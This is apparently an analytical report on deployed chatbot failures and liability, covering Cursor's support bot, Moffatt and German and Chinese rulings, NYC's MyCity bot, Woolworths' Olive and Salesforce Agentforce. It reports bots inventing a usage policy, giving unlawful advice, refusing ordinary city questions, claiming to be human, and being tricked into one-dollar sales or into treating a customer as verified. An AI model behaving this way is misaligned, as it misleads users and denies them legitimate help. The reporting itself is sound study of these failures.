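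Cursor co-founder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." Goldman reports that he attributed the email to an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* gives his later explanation that the logouts appeared to come from a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Cursor fixed the bug, refunded the user and began labelling AI replies in its email support.

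The company has not published how it built Sam or what documents the agent had. The user asked why the logouts were happening, and the cause was a bug that the company was still investigating. Device limits are a common reason for such logouts in other software, so a model with no better information would have been likely to give that explanation.

Cursor had misled the user about who was writing as well as about the rule, and the false rule was more convincing because it seemed to come from an employee. A customer who thinks an employee is writing will assume that the employee knows the policy or has looked it up. Labeling replies as AI-generated is an improvement because it removes that assumption, but it does not make the replies more accurate, and none of the changes Truell announced would stop the agent from inventing another rule.

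Truell also described the process loosely, writing that the company used "AI-assisted responses as the first filter for email support". "AI-assisted" normally suggests that a person writes or approves the reply with help from a model, but Goldman reports that no human was behind Sam's email.

A false restriction like Sam's is harder to discover than a false benefit like the one Air Canada's chatbot offered. Moffatt was bound to discover the error when he asked the airline for the refund. A customer told that a product works on only one device may obey, buy a second subscription or leave. Cursor learned of the error because a user posted about it and other customers objected. As with Tessa, a lack of complaints would have been little evidence that nothing was wrong.

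### A promise in Hangzhou

Courts in China and Germany have since ruled on AI systems that compose their own answers. The rulings are hard to compare without knowing what each claimant had to prove.

| Decision | What the court had to decide | Did the claimant need to show carelessness? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt*, Canada, February 2024 | Whether the company negligently misled a customer who reasonably relied on the answer | Yes | Small-claims decision |
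| Hangzhou, China, January 2026 | Whether a chatbot's promise bound its developer, and whether the developer was at fault for a false answer | Yes, for the false answer | Final |
| Hamm, Germany, May 12, 2026 | Whether a clinic had misled consumers about its doctors | No, for an order to stop | Court allowed an appeal |
| Munich, Germany, May 28, 2026 | Whether false statements in a search summary were Google's own | No, for an order to stop | Interim order; Google said it would appeal |

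In June 2025, a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it made up a campus. When Liang objected, the system replied that it would pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000*. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

The court held that an AI system has no legal capacity to make a binding promise of its own. Sixth Tone reports that the court added that the developer had not authorised the system to make promises on the company's behalf. The court applied a fault-based test to the false information, and the law firm Gowling WLG sums up the Chinese approach as "pragmatic on accuracy".

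This conflicts with *Moffatt* less than it may seem. Rivers compensated Moffatt for having been misled and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract, though in that case the compensation came to roughly what the chatbot had offered. The systems were also used differently. Liang asked a general assistant about an institution its provider did not run, while Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own fares. A deployer that has an agent decide refunds would find it much harder to argue that the agent had no authority to speak for it.

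### A clinic's chatbot in Hamm

The Hamm case is closer to ordinary customer service. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments, and its directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When asked about their qualifications in April 2025, the chatbot on its website answered that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Its replies to two further questions called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments". Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist.

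The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and has published the judgment. Aesthetify told the Higher Regional Court of Hamm that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's web pages and frequently asked questions, which were stored in a database for retrieval. These texts contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. The association did not accept this account of the training, and the court did not need to decide whether it was true. If that account is right, the chatbot gave false answers even though its sources were accurate. The clinic's website had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked there, and the model may have attached those titles to the directors.

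Aesthetify also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, using statistical probabilities, so no human had decided on any particular answer. The court rejected this argument because the clinic had chosen to run the chatbot and could set its limits. The court found proof of that control in the clinic's response to the association's warning letter. Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off, added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist), and installed a filter that suppressed the same word in replies.

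The court compared the chatbot with a contract generator that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had considered in 2021. That program assembled contracts from passages that people had written in advance, and the Federal Court had treated its output as an act of the company behind it. The judges in Hamm acknowledged that Aesthetify's chatbot might not work from stored passages, but held that this made no difference because in both cases software handled the individual request without human involvement. Under this reasoning, whether a chatbot is scripted does not affect whether its output counts as the deployer's act.

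The court held that it could order Aesthetify to stop without proof of carelessness, but it considered whether the clinic had been careless in case that was wrong. It found that the clinic should have foreseen the problem, because it was obvious that people considering a cosmetic procedure would want to know whether the doctor is a specialist and that a chatbot might hallucinate an answer. It also found that the clinic could easily have prevented this before launch. Other deployers can apply the same standard by listing the questions customers are most likely to ask and testing those first. The court left open whether a deployer would also be responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

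The repair may not fully prevent statements of this kind, although the judgment records that the chatbot can no longer make them. The instruction is a rule in the prompt, and the filter, which is code, reliably removes only one word. The model could still use other words to describe the directors as fully qualified plastic surgeons. The filter might also block a true answer about an employee who is a specialist.

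DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats Hamm and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as static content. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the Hamm judgment as not final as of June 2026, with an appeal open to the Federal Court of Justice.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

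Two weeks after Hamm, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google shows with search results. A publishing house and its subsidiary had complained about two of them. When a user typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions and operating under changing names. It also linked the publisher to companies it had no connection to. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about other businesses, did not mention the publisher.

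German law distinguishes between making a statement and helping to spread someone else's. An ordinary search engine helps to spread statements, so its operator has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. A court can order whoever made a false and damaging statement to stop, even without prior notice or proof of fault. Google argued that the summaries merely displayed information from other websites.

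The court disagreed, mainly because the summaries answered the question in new words, arranged the material under headings found in none of the sources, gave advice on what to do and, above all, made claims that none of the linked pages made. The court attributed these claims to Google, which had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. It added that the publisher would otherwise have had little protection, because it could not sue the linked websites over claims they had not made.

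Google also relied on earlier rulings that search engines don't have to check everything they display, because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The court replied that people can navigate the internet with ordinary links, and that Google could compare its summaries with their source pages.

The decision is an interim order about specific statements, which makes it narrower than some of the commentary suggests. The court refused to ban two other statements. One, about working with a debt-collection company, was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true, and the other did not appear in the summaries. The court also considered whether a duty to check the content might arise only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide, because the publisher had complained on February 2, 2026, and a similar summary appeared on February 10.

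Google announced on June 12 that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). In MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, a spokesperson says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews displays web content.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) cites two German rulings from September 2025, one in Frankfurt that accepted such liability in principle under competition law and one in Hamburg over a chatbot's fabrication. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". The word "now" is premature, because appeals are possible or planned in the two most detailed cases. But the argument is, if anything, easier to make against a company that runs a customer-service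 agent. Google could at least point to the websites it had summarised. When an airline's agent misstates the airline's own refund policy, the only other party to blame is the vendor, and the court in Hamm held the clinic responsible for its contractor's work as well. Lawyers interviewed by National Magazine said it is an open question whether a Canadian customer could sue the vendor directly.

### Can the deployer expect users to check?

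Air Canada, Aesthetify and Google all argued that users could have found the truth for themselves. Air Canada had linked to the correct page. Aesthetify said people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles anyway, and Google made a similar point about the links in its summaries.

The judges in Hamm knew of no evidence that consumers generally think this way. They thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. The Munich court compared AI Overviews to newspaper headlines. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article would correct it. The summaries also made complete statements and carried no sign that they might be unreliable. The court added that the summaries would lose much of the usefulness Google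 claimed for them if users had to open every link to be safe.

The defence also looks weak given what checking would have involved. Moffatt needed only one click, but would then have had two contradictory statements from the same airline and no way to tell which was right. Thompson, in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, concludes that a link to the real policy does not make up for a chatbot's wrong summary of it. A reader of the Munich summary who opened the first source would have had to notice that the publisher's name was missing, and then search the other sources for the same accusation.

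Cursor's customer had even less to check the answer against. Asking support was the way to find out whether a device limit existed, because companies rarely list rules they do not have, and a new limit might not yet have appeared in the subscription terms.

The defence has more force where the claimant must prove reasonable reliance, as in Canada. Sookman told National Magazine that reliance may be harder to prove for a customer who knows that an answer comes from an AI system and that such systems can be unreliable. Cursor's new label might therefore help the company in a dispute even if the systems that replaced Sam make just as many mistakes. A prominent warning might also have weakened one of the Munich court's reasons, but not its view that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if others could disprove it.

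A company that tells customers its agent follows fixed rules or answers only from official policy gives them a reason not to check its answers. The company can then hardly argue that they should have known better, and regulators may also examine the description itself as a product claim.

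## MyCity and Olive: answers said to come from official information

When New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023, the mayor said that the city had limited it to accurate information, so people could expect correct answers. The chatbot later told landlords and employers that they could do things the law forbids. Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, quoted some wrong prices in early 2026, but the company said that the remarks that made Olive notorious came from an old script.

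### What New York promised

The chatbot was part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's online services together, and ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, on subjects including complying with regulations and avoiding fines. The same press release described the chatbot as a pilot still in beta testing.

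At the launch, Mayor Eric Adams warned that an AI system with access to the entire internet will pick up misinformation (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). He said the city had therefore stopped its bot from going "outside the span of what we know is accurate information", and that users would get "the accurate and correct information". Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that the city had limited the bot's sources to material published by its Department of Small Business Services.

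Adams was describing retrieval grounding, and part of his reasoning is sound. A bot that works from city web pages is less likely to repeat a stranger's blog post. But even with limits on what the search program could fetch, the model could still draw on its training data whenever the city's pages did not settle a question.

### The Markup's test

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, tried the bot about five months after the launch. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published in March 2024, describes questions a landlord or employer might well ask. Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the nonprofit Legal Services NYC, then ran her own test and found the last two errors in this table.

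| Question | The bot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though an employer can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| Must an employer tell staff about schedule changes? | No regulations apply | Regulations do apply |
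| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under a federal rule |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Is there a limit on residential rent? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |

The answers also varied. The bot once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz asked a similar question and got the right answer. A city employee who tried the question once before the launch could easily have gotten the right answer too.

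These tests show that the bot gave false answers to plain questions about its own subject, but not how often. The Markup and Black picked rules they already knew, and many visitors must have asked easier questions. Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the city's technology office, said the bot had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". That may well be true, but a restaurant owner who stopped taking cash on the bot's advice would still have been misled.

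The warnings did not make up for this. At the time of the test, the city told visitors on the chatbot's page that the bot was "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". The page also had a small note that the bot might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. Brown told Engadget that the site clearly marked the bot as a pilot and encouraged users to double-check its responses.

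After the story came out, the city kept the bot online and rewrote the page. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the city now told visitors to check answers against the links provided and not to use the answers "as legal or professional advice". But the bot often gave no links. The city had also invited business owners to ask how to comply with regulations, which is very close to asking for legal advice. When The Markup asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it still answered yes.

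At a panel that March, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner of small business services, brought up Air Canada's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government."

### How retrieval grounding fails

The city has not published the passages that the bot received with each question, and Microsoft declined to discuss its role with The Markup. So any explanation of a particular wrong answer is an inference. But retrieval grounding has only a few steps, and typical systems work like this:

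1. Someone chooses the documents. Software cuts them into passages and stores a list of numbers for each one, calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a question arrives, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and fetches the few passages that are closest.
3. The model writes a reply from those passages, usually under an instruction to use nothing else.

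**Stale data** enters at the first step. The stored copy of a page may be older than the live page, or the live page may be out of date. No later step checks the passage against the current rule, so the model can repeat an old rule accurately. This could explain the bot's claim that there was no law about cash. The city council passed that law in 2020, and a page written before then would have supported the claim.

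**The wrong passage** can come back at the second step because the search picks text that resembles the question, whether or not it answers it. This may have happened with the voucher question. According to Quartz, the city's website explains that landlords may not discriminate "based on lawful source of income", but an owner who asks about "section 8 vouchers" uses none of those words. A page about how landlords sign up for the voucher programme might score higher, and a model using it could answer that signing up is optional.

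Sometimes the correct rule is on a city website but missing from the bot's collection. At launch, the bot's sources were pages for small businesses, which may have contained little about evictions or rent limits. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, the search returns the closest passages even if they are irrelevant. The model should then admit that it does not know, but the instruction to do so is only a prompted rule. If the model answers anyway, it is likely to rely on what is generally true elsewhere. Many places in the United States let landlords refuse vouchers and shops refuse cash, so two of the bot's answers would have been right in another city. Differences between cities cannot explain the answer about funeral prices, since that rule is federal.

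The bot's mistake about its own disclaimer is probably another example. The city had put the new warning on the web page around the chat window. If nobody also added it to the system prompt or the document collection, the model had no access to it.

Finally, the model may **misread a correct passage**. The rule on tips is easy to get wrong because an employer may not take tips but may sometimes count them towards the minimum wage. A model given a passage about counting tips could wrongly answer that employers may take them. The clinic's chatbot in Hamm may have made a similar mistake.

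The ten wrong answers about vouchers suggest a problem with the search or the documents more than a misreading by the model. If the model had received a clear statement of the rule every time, it would probably have answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. The occasional correct answers could have come from randomness in the model's wording or from changes the city made between tests.

Several of the false answers also deny that a rule exists. The bot wrote that "there are no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash" and that there were no restrictions on rent. A grounded system is poorly suited to making such claims because it retrieves only a handful of passages from thousands of pages, and from those it cannot distinguish a rule that the search missed from one that was never made. A careful deployer could have the bot reply that it found no such rule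 and tell the user where to ask.

### From false answers to refusals

Adams promised to fix the bot. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that made mistakes in its early days and was now "almost perfected". In March 2025 the city added articles from 311, its general information service, to the bot's sources.

The bot also often refused to answer, according to the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) by the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog. It replied to questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance with an apology and a statement that its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics", even though these were city government topics. The technology office had itself reviewed 48 questions that the bot should have answered, of which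 it had failed to answer 23, including one about the current mayor.

Trivial changes in wording could decide whether the bot answered. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors changed the ending to "for 5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also made a difference. The auditors pointed out that this could disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

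A minimum score for passages would produce behaviour like this. The software would refuse whenever no passage reached the minimum, and a small change in wording could move a passage across it. But this would not explain why the auditors got first a refusal and then a detailed answer when they asked an identical question about restaurant trash twice. The model itself may have generated the refusals, or the city may have updated its data in between. In either case, the city seems to have exchanged one kind of error for another, since a stricter bot answers fewer questions that it should refuse but refuses more that it could answer.

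The technology office rejected the criticism. In its written reply, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) published with the audit, it reported accuracy of over 95% every week, "nearly zero hallucinations" and negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses. Each of these figures depends heavily on how the office counted:

- **Accuracy.** The office divided by the number of prompts it had "recorded" and not by the number of questions people had asked. Using the second number, the auditors got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out responses that it had marked as having room for improvement.
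- **Feedback.** People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. That is 71% of the ratings but only about 2% of the questions. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many answers were bad, since annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, and the office's method treats everyone who left none as satisfied.
- **Hallucinations.** The office defined these as false or fabricated responses, including any based on material outside the two official sources. A refusal would not normally count, so a bot that refused every question could report no hallucinations at all.

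The claim about hallucinations may therefore have been roughly true by 2025, though perhaps mainly because the bot had become less useful. The auditors retested answers the press had reported as wrong, and the examples they published are refusals and inconsistencies, not false statements of law.

Two years after the MyCity chatbot launched, officials told the auditors they had no plans to take it out of beta testing. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot, which cost around half a million dollars, "functionally unusable" and an example of wasteful spending. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the newsroom's stories and suggested cutting the chatbot. By February 4 the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended".

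### Olive's mother

Woolworths introduced Olive as a website chatbot in 2018, and it now also answers many of the company's customer service calls. In February 2026, callers complained that Olive had started talking about its family. When one caller gave a date of birth, Olive said its mother was born in the same year. It also mentioned an uncle, "one of the 1st ever fuel cells", and then asked for a postcode, according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*.

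Woolworths said that these remarks, which sound like an LLM going off topic, were scripted. A staff member had written several responses about birthdays years earlier as "a more personal way for Olive to connect with customers", and the company said it had now removed them. Cam Wilson, an Australian technology journalist, reports that the company described Olive as an AI assistant that uses pre-programmed scripts for some responses, which makes it a hybrid system.

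Woolworths has not published the script, but most of the reports fit its account. The remarks came at the same point in the call, more than one customer heard about a relative born in the same year, and Olive then returned smoothly to its next question. However, a user on X wrote that Olive "kept claiming to be a real person" in a call with the user's mother, which the company's statement about birthday lines does not obviously cover.

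Outsiders still blamed generative AI. *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (Roche, 2026) treated the episode as an example of what happens when companies run generative AI without proper safeguards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, filed it under a title stating that Olive had reportedly "generated" the anecdotes after an upgrade to Gemini, Google's AI model. An AFP story published by RNZ, *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), quoted the company's explanation but ended with a warning that AI agents can hallucinate.

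Customers did not have the upgraded Olive yet, though it was reasonable to suspect the upgrade because Woolworths had announced a partnership with Google in January. Roche's own article says the rollout would begin later in the year, and Woolworths Group (2026) announced in late June that it would take place in July. However, Wilson found that a supplier, Genesys, had already published an account of Woolworths using Google's cloud AI to run Olive's voice. Callers may have heard old scripted lines through a much newer voice system, which would have made the lines harder to recognise as scripted.

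Callers could not tell which part of Olive had produced a given sentence. By the company's account, a person wrote the story about an uncle who was a fuel cell, and the generative part of Olive may have produced the wrong price for a can of tomatoes. A caller would probably have guessed the opposite, because the story seems like something only a language model would make up and the price seems like something a computer has looked up.

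NEDA had called Tessa rule-based to assure people that it was safe, whereas Woolworths used the word "scripted" to explain an embarrassment. The Robin Report's *Woolworths’ Chatbot Went Rogue* said that the distinction between scripted and generated lines would seem moot to many customers, and it probably was for someone who only wanted to reschedule a delivery. But it matters for judging the technology, because the lines are evidence of poor maintenance, not of a model out of control. Staff had left them in place for years while the company changed the system around them.

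### Olive's prices

The price errors got much less attention, although they could cost customers money. Particle.news' *Woolworths Reins In 'Olive' After Odd Banter and Pricing Errors* reports that The Age, a Melbourne newspaper, tested Olive and found that its prices for some canned tomatoes did not match the Woolworths website. Over60, a news site for older Australians, reports that Olive got other items right. Neither report gives how many products were checked or how many prices were wrong, so they don't provide enough information to calculate an error rate. Woolworths confirmed it was looking into the issue but gave no cause.

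The explanation that has circulated comes from Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), he separates the prices from the scripted remarks and suggests that the grounding was weak. He writes that an LLM has no access to today's prices unless software connects it to a live database, and that it can quote old ones if the connection is poor. His hypothesis is sensible, but he is outside the company and Woolworths has not confirmed it.

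Stale data would fit the mixture of right and wrong prices that Over60 describes. Supermarkets change prices often, so even a week-old price list will contain some errors, but the prices that haven't changed will still be correct. The correct prices also make it unlikely that Olive had no price data at all, since a model guessing from memory would rarely give the exact price.

The search may also have retrieved the wrong passage. For canned tomatoes, it could return the correct current price of a different brand or size. Gal's experience suggests this kind of error. When he asked Olive for the price of a product, it checked whether the item was in stock and explained the pickup fees, so it had apparently fetched information about the right product but not the information he wanted. To find out whether a wrong price was out of date or belonged to another product, Woolworths could compare it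 with the product's earlier prices and with the current prices of similar products.

Deployers can avoid most of this problem because a price, unlike a rule about tips, is a single value in a database. Software can look up the product, insert the price into the reply and stop the model from writing prices itself. The model could still pick the wrong product, but the customer would see the product's name next to the price.

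Woolworths relied at least partly on a warning on its page for Olive, which told customers that the assistant might make mistakes and that they should "always check the product label". This is good advice about allergens, but the label on a can does not usually show the price.

The announcement of the new Olive did not mention the wrong prices. It said that the company had "implemented guardrails for Olive to follow", without describing them, and that customers would review and approve all items before checkout. The statement about customer review is more useful because anyone with the app can test it. If the checkout takes its prices from the store's database, customers could also notice during the review that Olive had quoted a wrong price.

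### A car for one dollar

Olive gave wrong prices to people who had simply asked for them. A chatbot at a Chevrolet dealership in the United States became famous in December 2023 for "agreeing" to sell a car for one dollar, but The Markup describes the people responsible as practical jokers who had discovered they could trick the bot.

In such a case the user, not the system, comes up with the price and gets the model to accept it, for example by telling it to agree with whatever the customer says. Developers train models to give the deployer's instructions priority over the user's messages, but a user can sometimes override those instructions. Gal mentions a similar episode from January 2024, when a frustrated customer of the delivery firm DPD got its chatbot to swear and write a poem criticising the company.

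Better grounding would have done little for the dealership, because the model could have agreed to a price of one dollar even when given the correct price list. The dealer is protected if the chatbot cannot complete a sale, or if the sales software refuses any price below the list. A rule against agreeing to silly prices would have changed nothing for Olive, because nobody had proposed such a price.

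The two cases also differ in who can be harmed. The jokers knew the car was not for sale at a dollar, so they would have struggled to show that they reasonably relied on the answer. A shopper on a tight budget who asks about tomatoes has no reason to doubt the answer.

Deployers have an incentive to blame the user, as NEDA did with Tessa. The full conversation usually shows whether the user caused the error. If the one-dollar price first appears in the customer's message, the customer led the bot to it. The Markup's questions to the MyCity bot contained no false claims and no instructions to the model, so the errors came from the bot.

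## Salesforce Agentforce: from autonomous agents to scripts

NEDA, New York City and Woolworths all relied on another company's technology, and deployers like them need the vendor to explain which limits on the agent actually work. Salesforce, a US company that makes software for managing customer records, is one such vendor. Since 2024 it has sold Agentforce, a platform that other organisations use to build agents for customer service, sales and other work. Salesforce first promoted these agents for their autonomy, and a year later for how closely a script could control them. Many deployers heard both messages. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* cites the company's count of more than 18,500 customers adopting or deploying Agentforce.

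### What Salesforce promised in 2024

When Salesforce (2024) unveiled Agentforce in September 2024, it contrasted the product with "now-outdated copilots and chatbots". Salesforce said the new agents would find the right data, plan a task and carry out the plan without human intervention. It said the service agent could handle a wide range of problems "without preprogrammed scenarios". It compared Agentforce to a self-driving car and added that it operated within each organisation's "customized guardrails". In the small print, the company told customers to base purchases on features that already existed. Parts of the reasoning engine were not due until February 2025.

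The launch announcement did not explain how the guardrails would be enforced. When the product went on general sale in October, Salesforce (2024) said companies could write instructions and guardrails in natural language, so at least some of the guardrails were prompted rules. The October announcement also promised a digital workforce that "operates without constraints", though in context this probably meant companies could add agents without the usual limits on hiring staff.

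Some of the product ran as ordinary code even then. An agent acted by starting workflows or programs that the company using it had built on Salesforce's platform, and the model chose which one to start and when. According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, published after the redesign, even a simple request needed at least three calls to the LLM: one to pick a topic, one to pick an action and one to write the reply. If a customer asked where an order was, the model had to choose to verify the customer and then to look up the order.

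According to the guide, this version had "no mechanism to enforce a sequence of steps", which seems too harsh. MarTech's *Salesforce announces initiatives to bring trust and governance to AI agents*, which describes the product before Agent Script, mentions filters that could block an action based on stored information, such as whether the customer had been verified. Deployers could therefore already enforce some rules in code, but they had to know that the agent might not follow a written instruction, whereas a filter would be enforced.

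### The failures behind the change

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on LLMs. The best-known example came from Vivint, a home security company that used Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers. Vivint had instructed the agent to send a satisfaction survey after every interaction, but it sometimes failed to do so, for unspecified reasons. According to a summary on Longport, an investment platform, Vivint and Salesforce solved this with "deterministic triggers", so that software sends the survey regardless of what the model does.

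The failure may also have biased Vivint's survey results upward. If the agent tended to omit the survey after long or difficult conversations, the customers with the most to complain about would have been the least likely to receive one.

Longport also reports that Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, said LLMs begin to omit instructions when given more than eight. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, described the same problem to TechTarget as a "prompt doom loop", in which the agent loses track as the instructions become more complicated. Eight is best treated as a rule of thumb from 2025, because the accounts of Krishnaprasad's remark don't specify a model or include test results. But if it is even roughly right, many company policies are too long to enforce by prompt, such as the airline policy Kang and colleagues analysed, which had 43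 requirements.

A third problem was drift. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Phil Mui, who runs software engineering for Agentforce, gives the example of a home builder's agent that is helping a visitor fill in an inquiry form. If the visitor asks, "How's the weather in Austin?", the agent can lose track of the form. Salesforce also uses "drift" more broadly. An agent it built to quiz its own sales staff on new products could stray from that purpose after receiving a new prompt or document, for example by fixating on a minor technical detail in a 50-page white paper.

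Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes the most worrying example, a test in early 2025. An engineer trying to break an early refund agent typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. At Vivint the model had left something out, but here it treated a customer's assertion as a fact. Repeated reminders to verify customers might not have helped, because the agent apparently treated this customer as already verified.

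None of these accounts includes a failure rate. Salesforce has little reason to invent faults in its own product, but some reason to emphasize faults that its new features fix. The closest thing to an overall figure comes from chief executive Marc Benioff, whom Morgan cites as saying that the company's agents were about 93% accurate. Even that rate becomes a problem when a task has several steps. If a task had five steps, each with an independent 93% chance of success, it would succeed only about 70% of the time.

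### How Agent Script and Agent Graph work

Salesforce introduced Agent Script, a language for writing agents, at its Dreamforce conference in October 2025. Nancy Xu, a vice president, said it allowed "more determinism and more control", according to Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents*. The redesigned platform became generally available in February 2026.

An Agent Script file mixes two kinds of instruction. *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026) explains that an arrow introduces logic, which software executes from top to bottom. A vertical bar introduces text for the model's prompt. If a developer writes "if the customer is verified, run the order lookup" as logic, the software runs the lookup every time the condition is true. The same words after a vertical bar are a request to the model. The guide for architects calls a prompt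 instruction to "always run" an action "a suggestion".

Developers can also have the software run an action at a fixed point, or they can offer the action to the model as a tool and let the model decide whether to use it. If a tool has a condition attached, the software leaves it off the list of tools it gives the model until that condition is true, so the model cannot use it before then, whatever the customer says.

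Salesforce's compiler turns the finished script into an Agent Graph, in which each node is a task and each edge is a permitted move to another task. During the conversation, a program called the Atlas Reasoning Engine follows the graph, calling the LLM at nodes that contain prompt text and running code at the others. It stores the agent's position and any results separately from the conversation. This should help the home builder's agent, because after the question about the weather, the software still has a record of where the visitor was in the form.

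The design resembles the hybrid that Balaji and colleagues built, and it still relies on the model for many steps. The guide lists eight points at which an agent may call an LLM, including choosing which part of the agent should handle a request (unless the choice is obvious), deciding what to do next, and writing the reply. Another is checking that the reply is grounded in the retrieved data, and this check has the same weaknesses as other LLM verifiers.

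Mui suggests deciding how much "subjectiveness" to allow in each step. There should be none in checking whether a customer has proved their identity, but the model can have almost complete freedom in wording a friendly request for an order number.

### An order query, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent, "Where is my order?" The agent in this illustration combines two examples published by Salesforce, with the identity check from *Agentforce Example* and the handling of a late parcel from *Agent Script Flow of Control*.

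| Step | What the code does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Offers the identity check and hides the order section, because the customer is not yet verified | Reads the question and chooses from what is on offer |
| Identity check | Emails a verification code once it has an address, then checks the code that the customer enters | Asks for the address and the code, and submits the code for checking |
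| Order lookup | Fetches the order and delivery date, and checks whether the parcel is late | Nothing |
| Prompt | Puts together the instructions that apply, with the date filled in | Nothing |
| Reply | Nothing | Writes the message |

Suppose order 1234 is late and now due on February 10, 2026. By the end of the fourth step, the software has produced a short prompt instructing the model to give the customer that date for the order and apologise for the delay. If the order had been on time, the software would have left out the instruction to apologise. The model also doesn't have to process a long list of rules for situations that have not arisen.

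In the 2024 design, the model could have skipped the identity check or answered without looking up the order, but here it can do neither. A customer can't reach the order section by typing "my very verified email", because that section opens only after the software has accepted the emailed code.

But the model still writes the last message. Because it is given the date, it will probably state it correctly, but it could add that the courier will arrive before noon or that the shop will refund the delivery charge. The code in this example does not check for such promises. The agent could accurately be described as software that verifies the customer and looks up the order, plus an AI model that writes the reply.

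### Guarantees that depend on the developer

Even the steps that run as code are only as strict as the developer makes them. Agent Script includes a function that lets the model fill in a variable from the conversation, which is sensible for collecting an email address. If a developer used it for the variable that records whether the customer is verified, the model could again mark customers as verified just because they said they were. The guide warns against letting the model set such variables, and an earlier post by Salesforce's engineers describes variables that only actions can set.

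A gate can also work correctly but check too little. In Salesforce's customer support example, the lookup for past orders receives an order number but not the customer's email address. The gate ensures that the customer has passed an identity check, but not that the order is theirs. A shop that copied the example would need to make the lookup itself check that the order belongs to the customer.

For testing the agent, the same tutorial suggests replacing the verification program with a stand-in that accepts any code. This is reasonable in a test, but if someone forgot to remove the stand-in, the script would look the same and anyone could pass the check. An inspector would therefore have to examine the program behind the check as well as the script.

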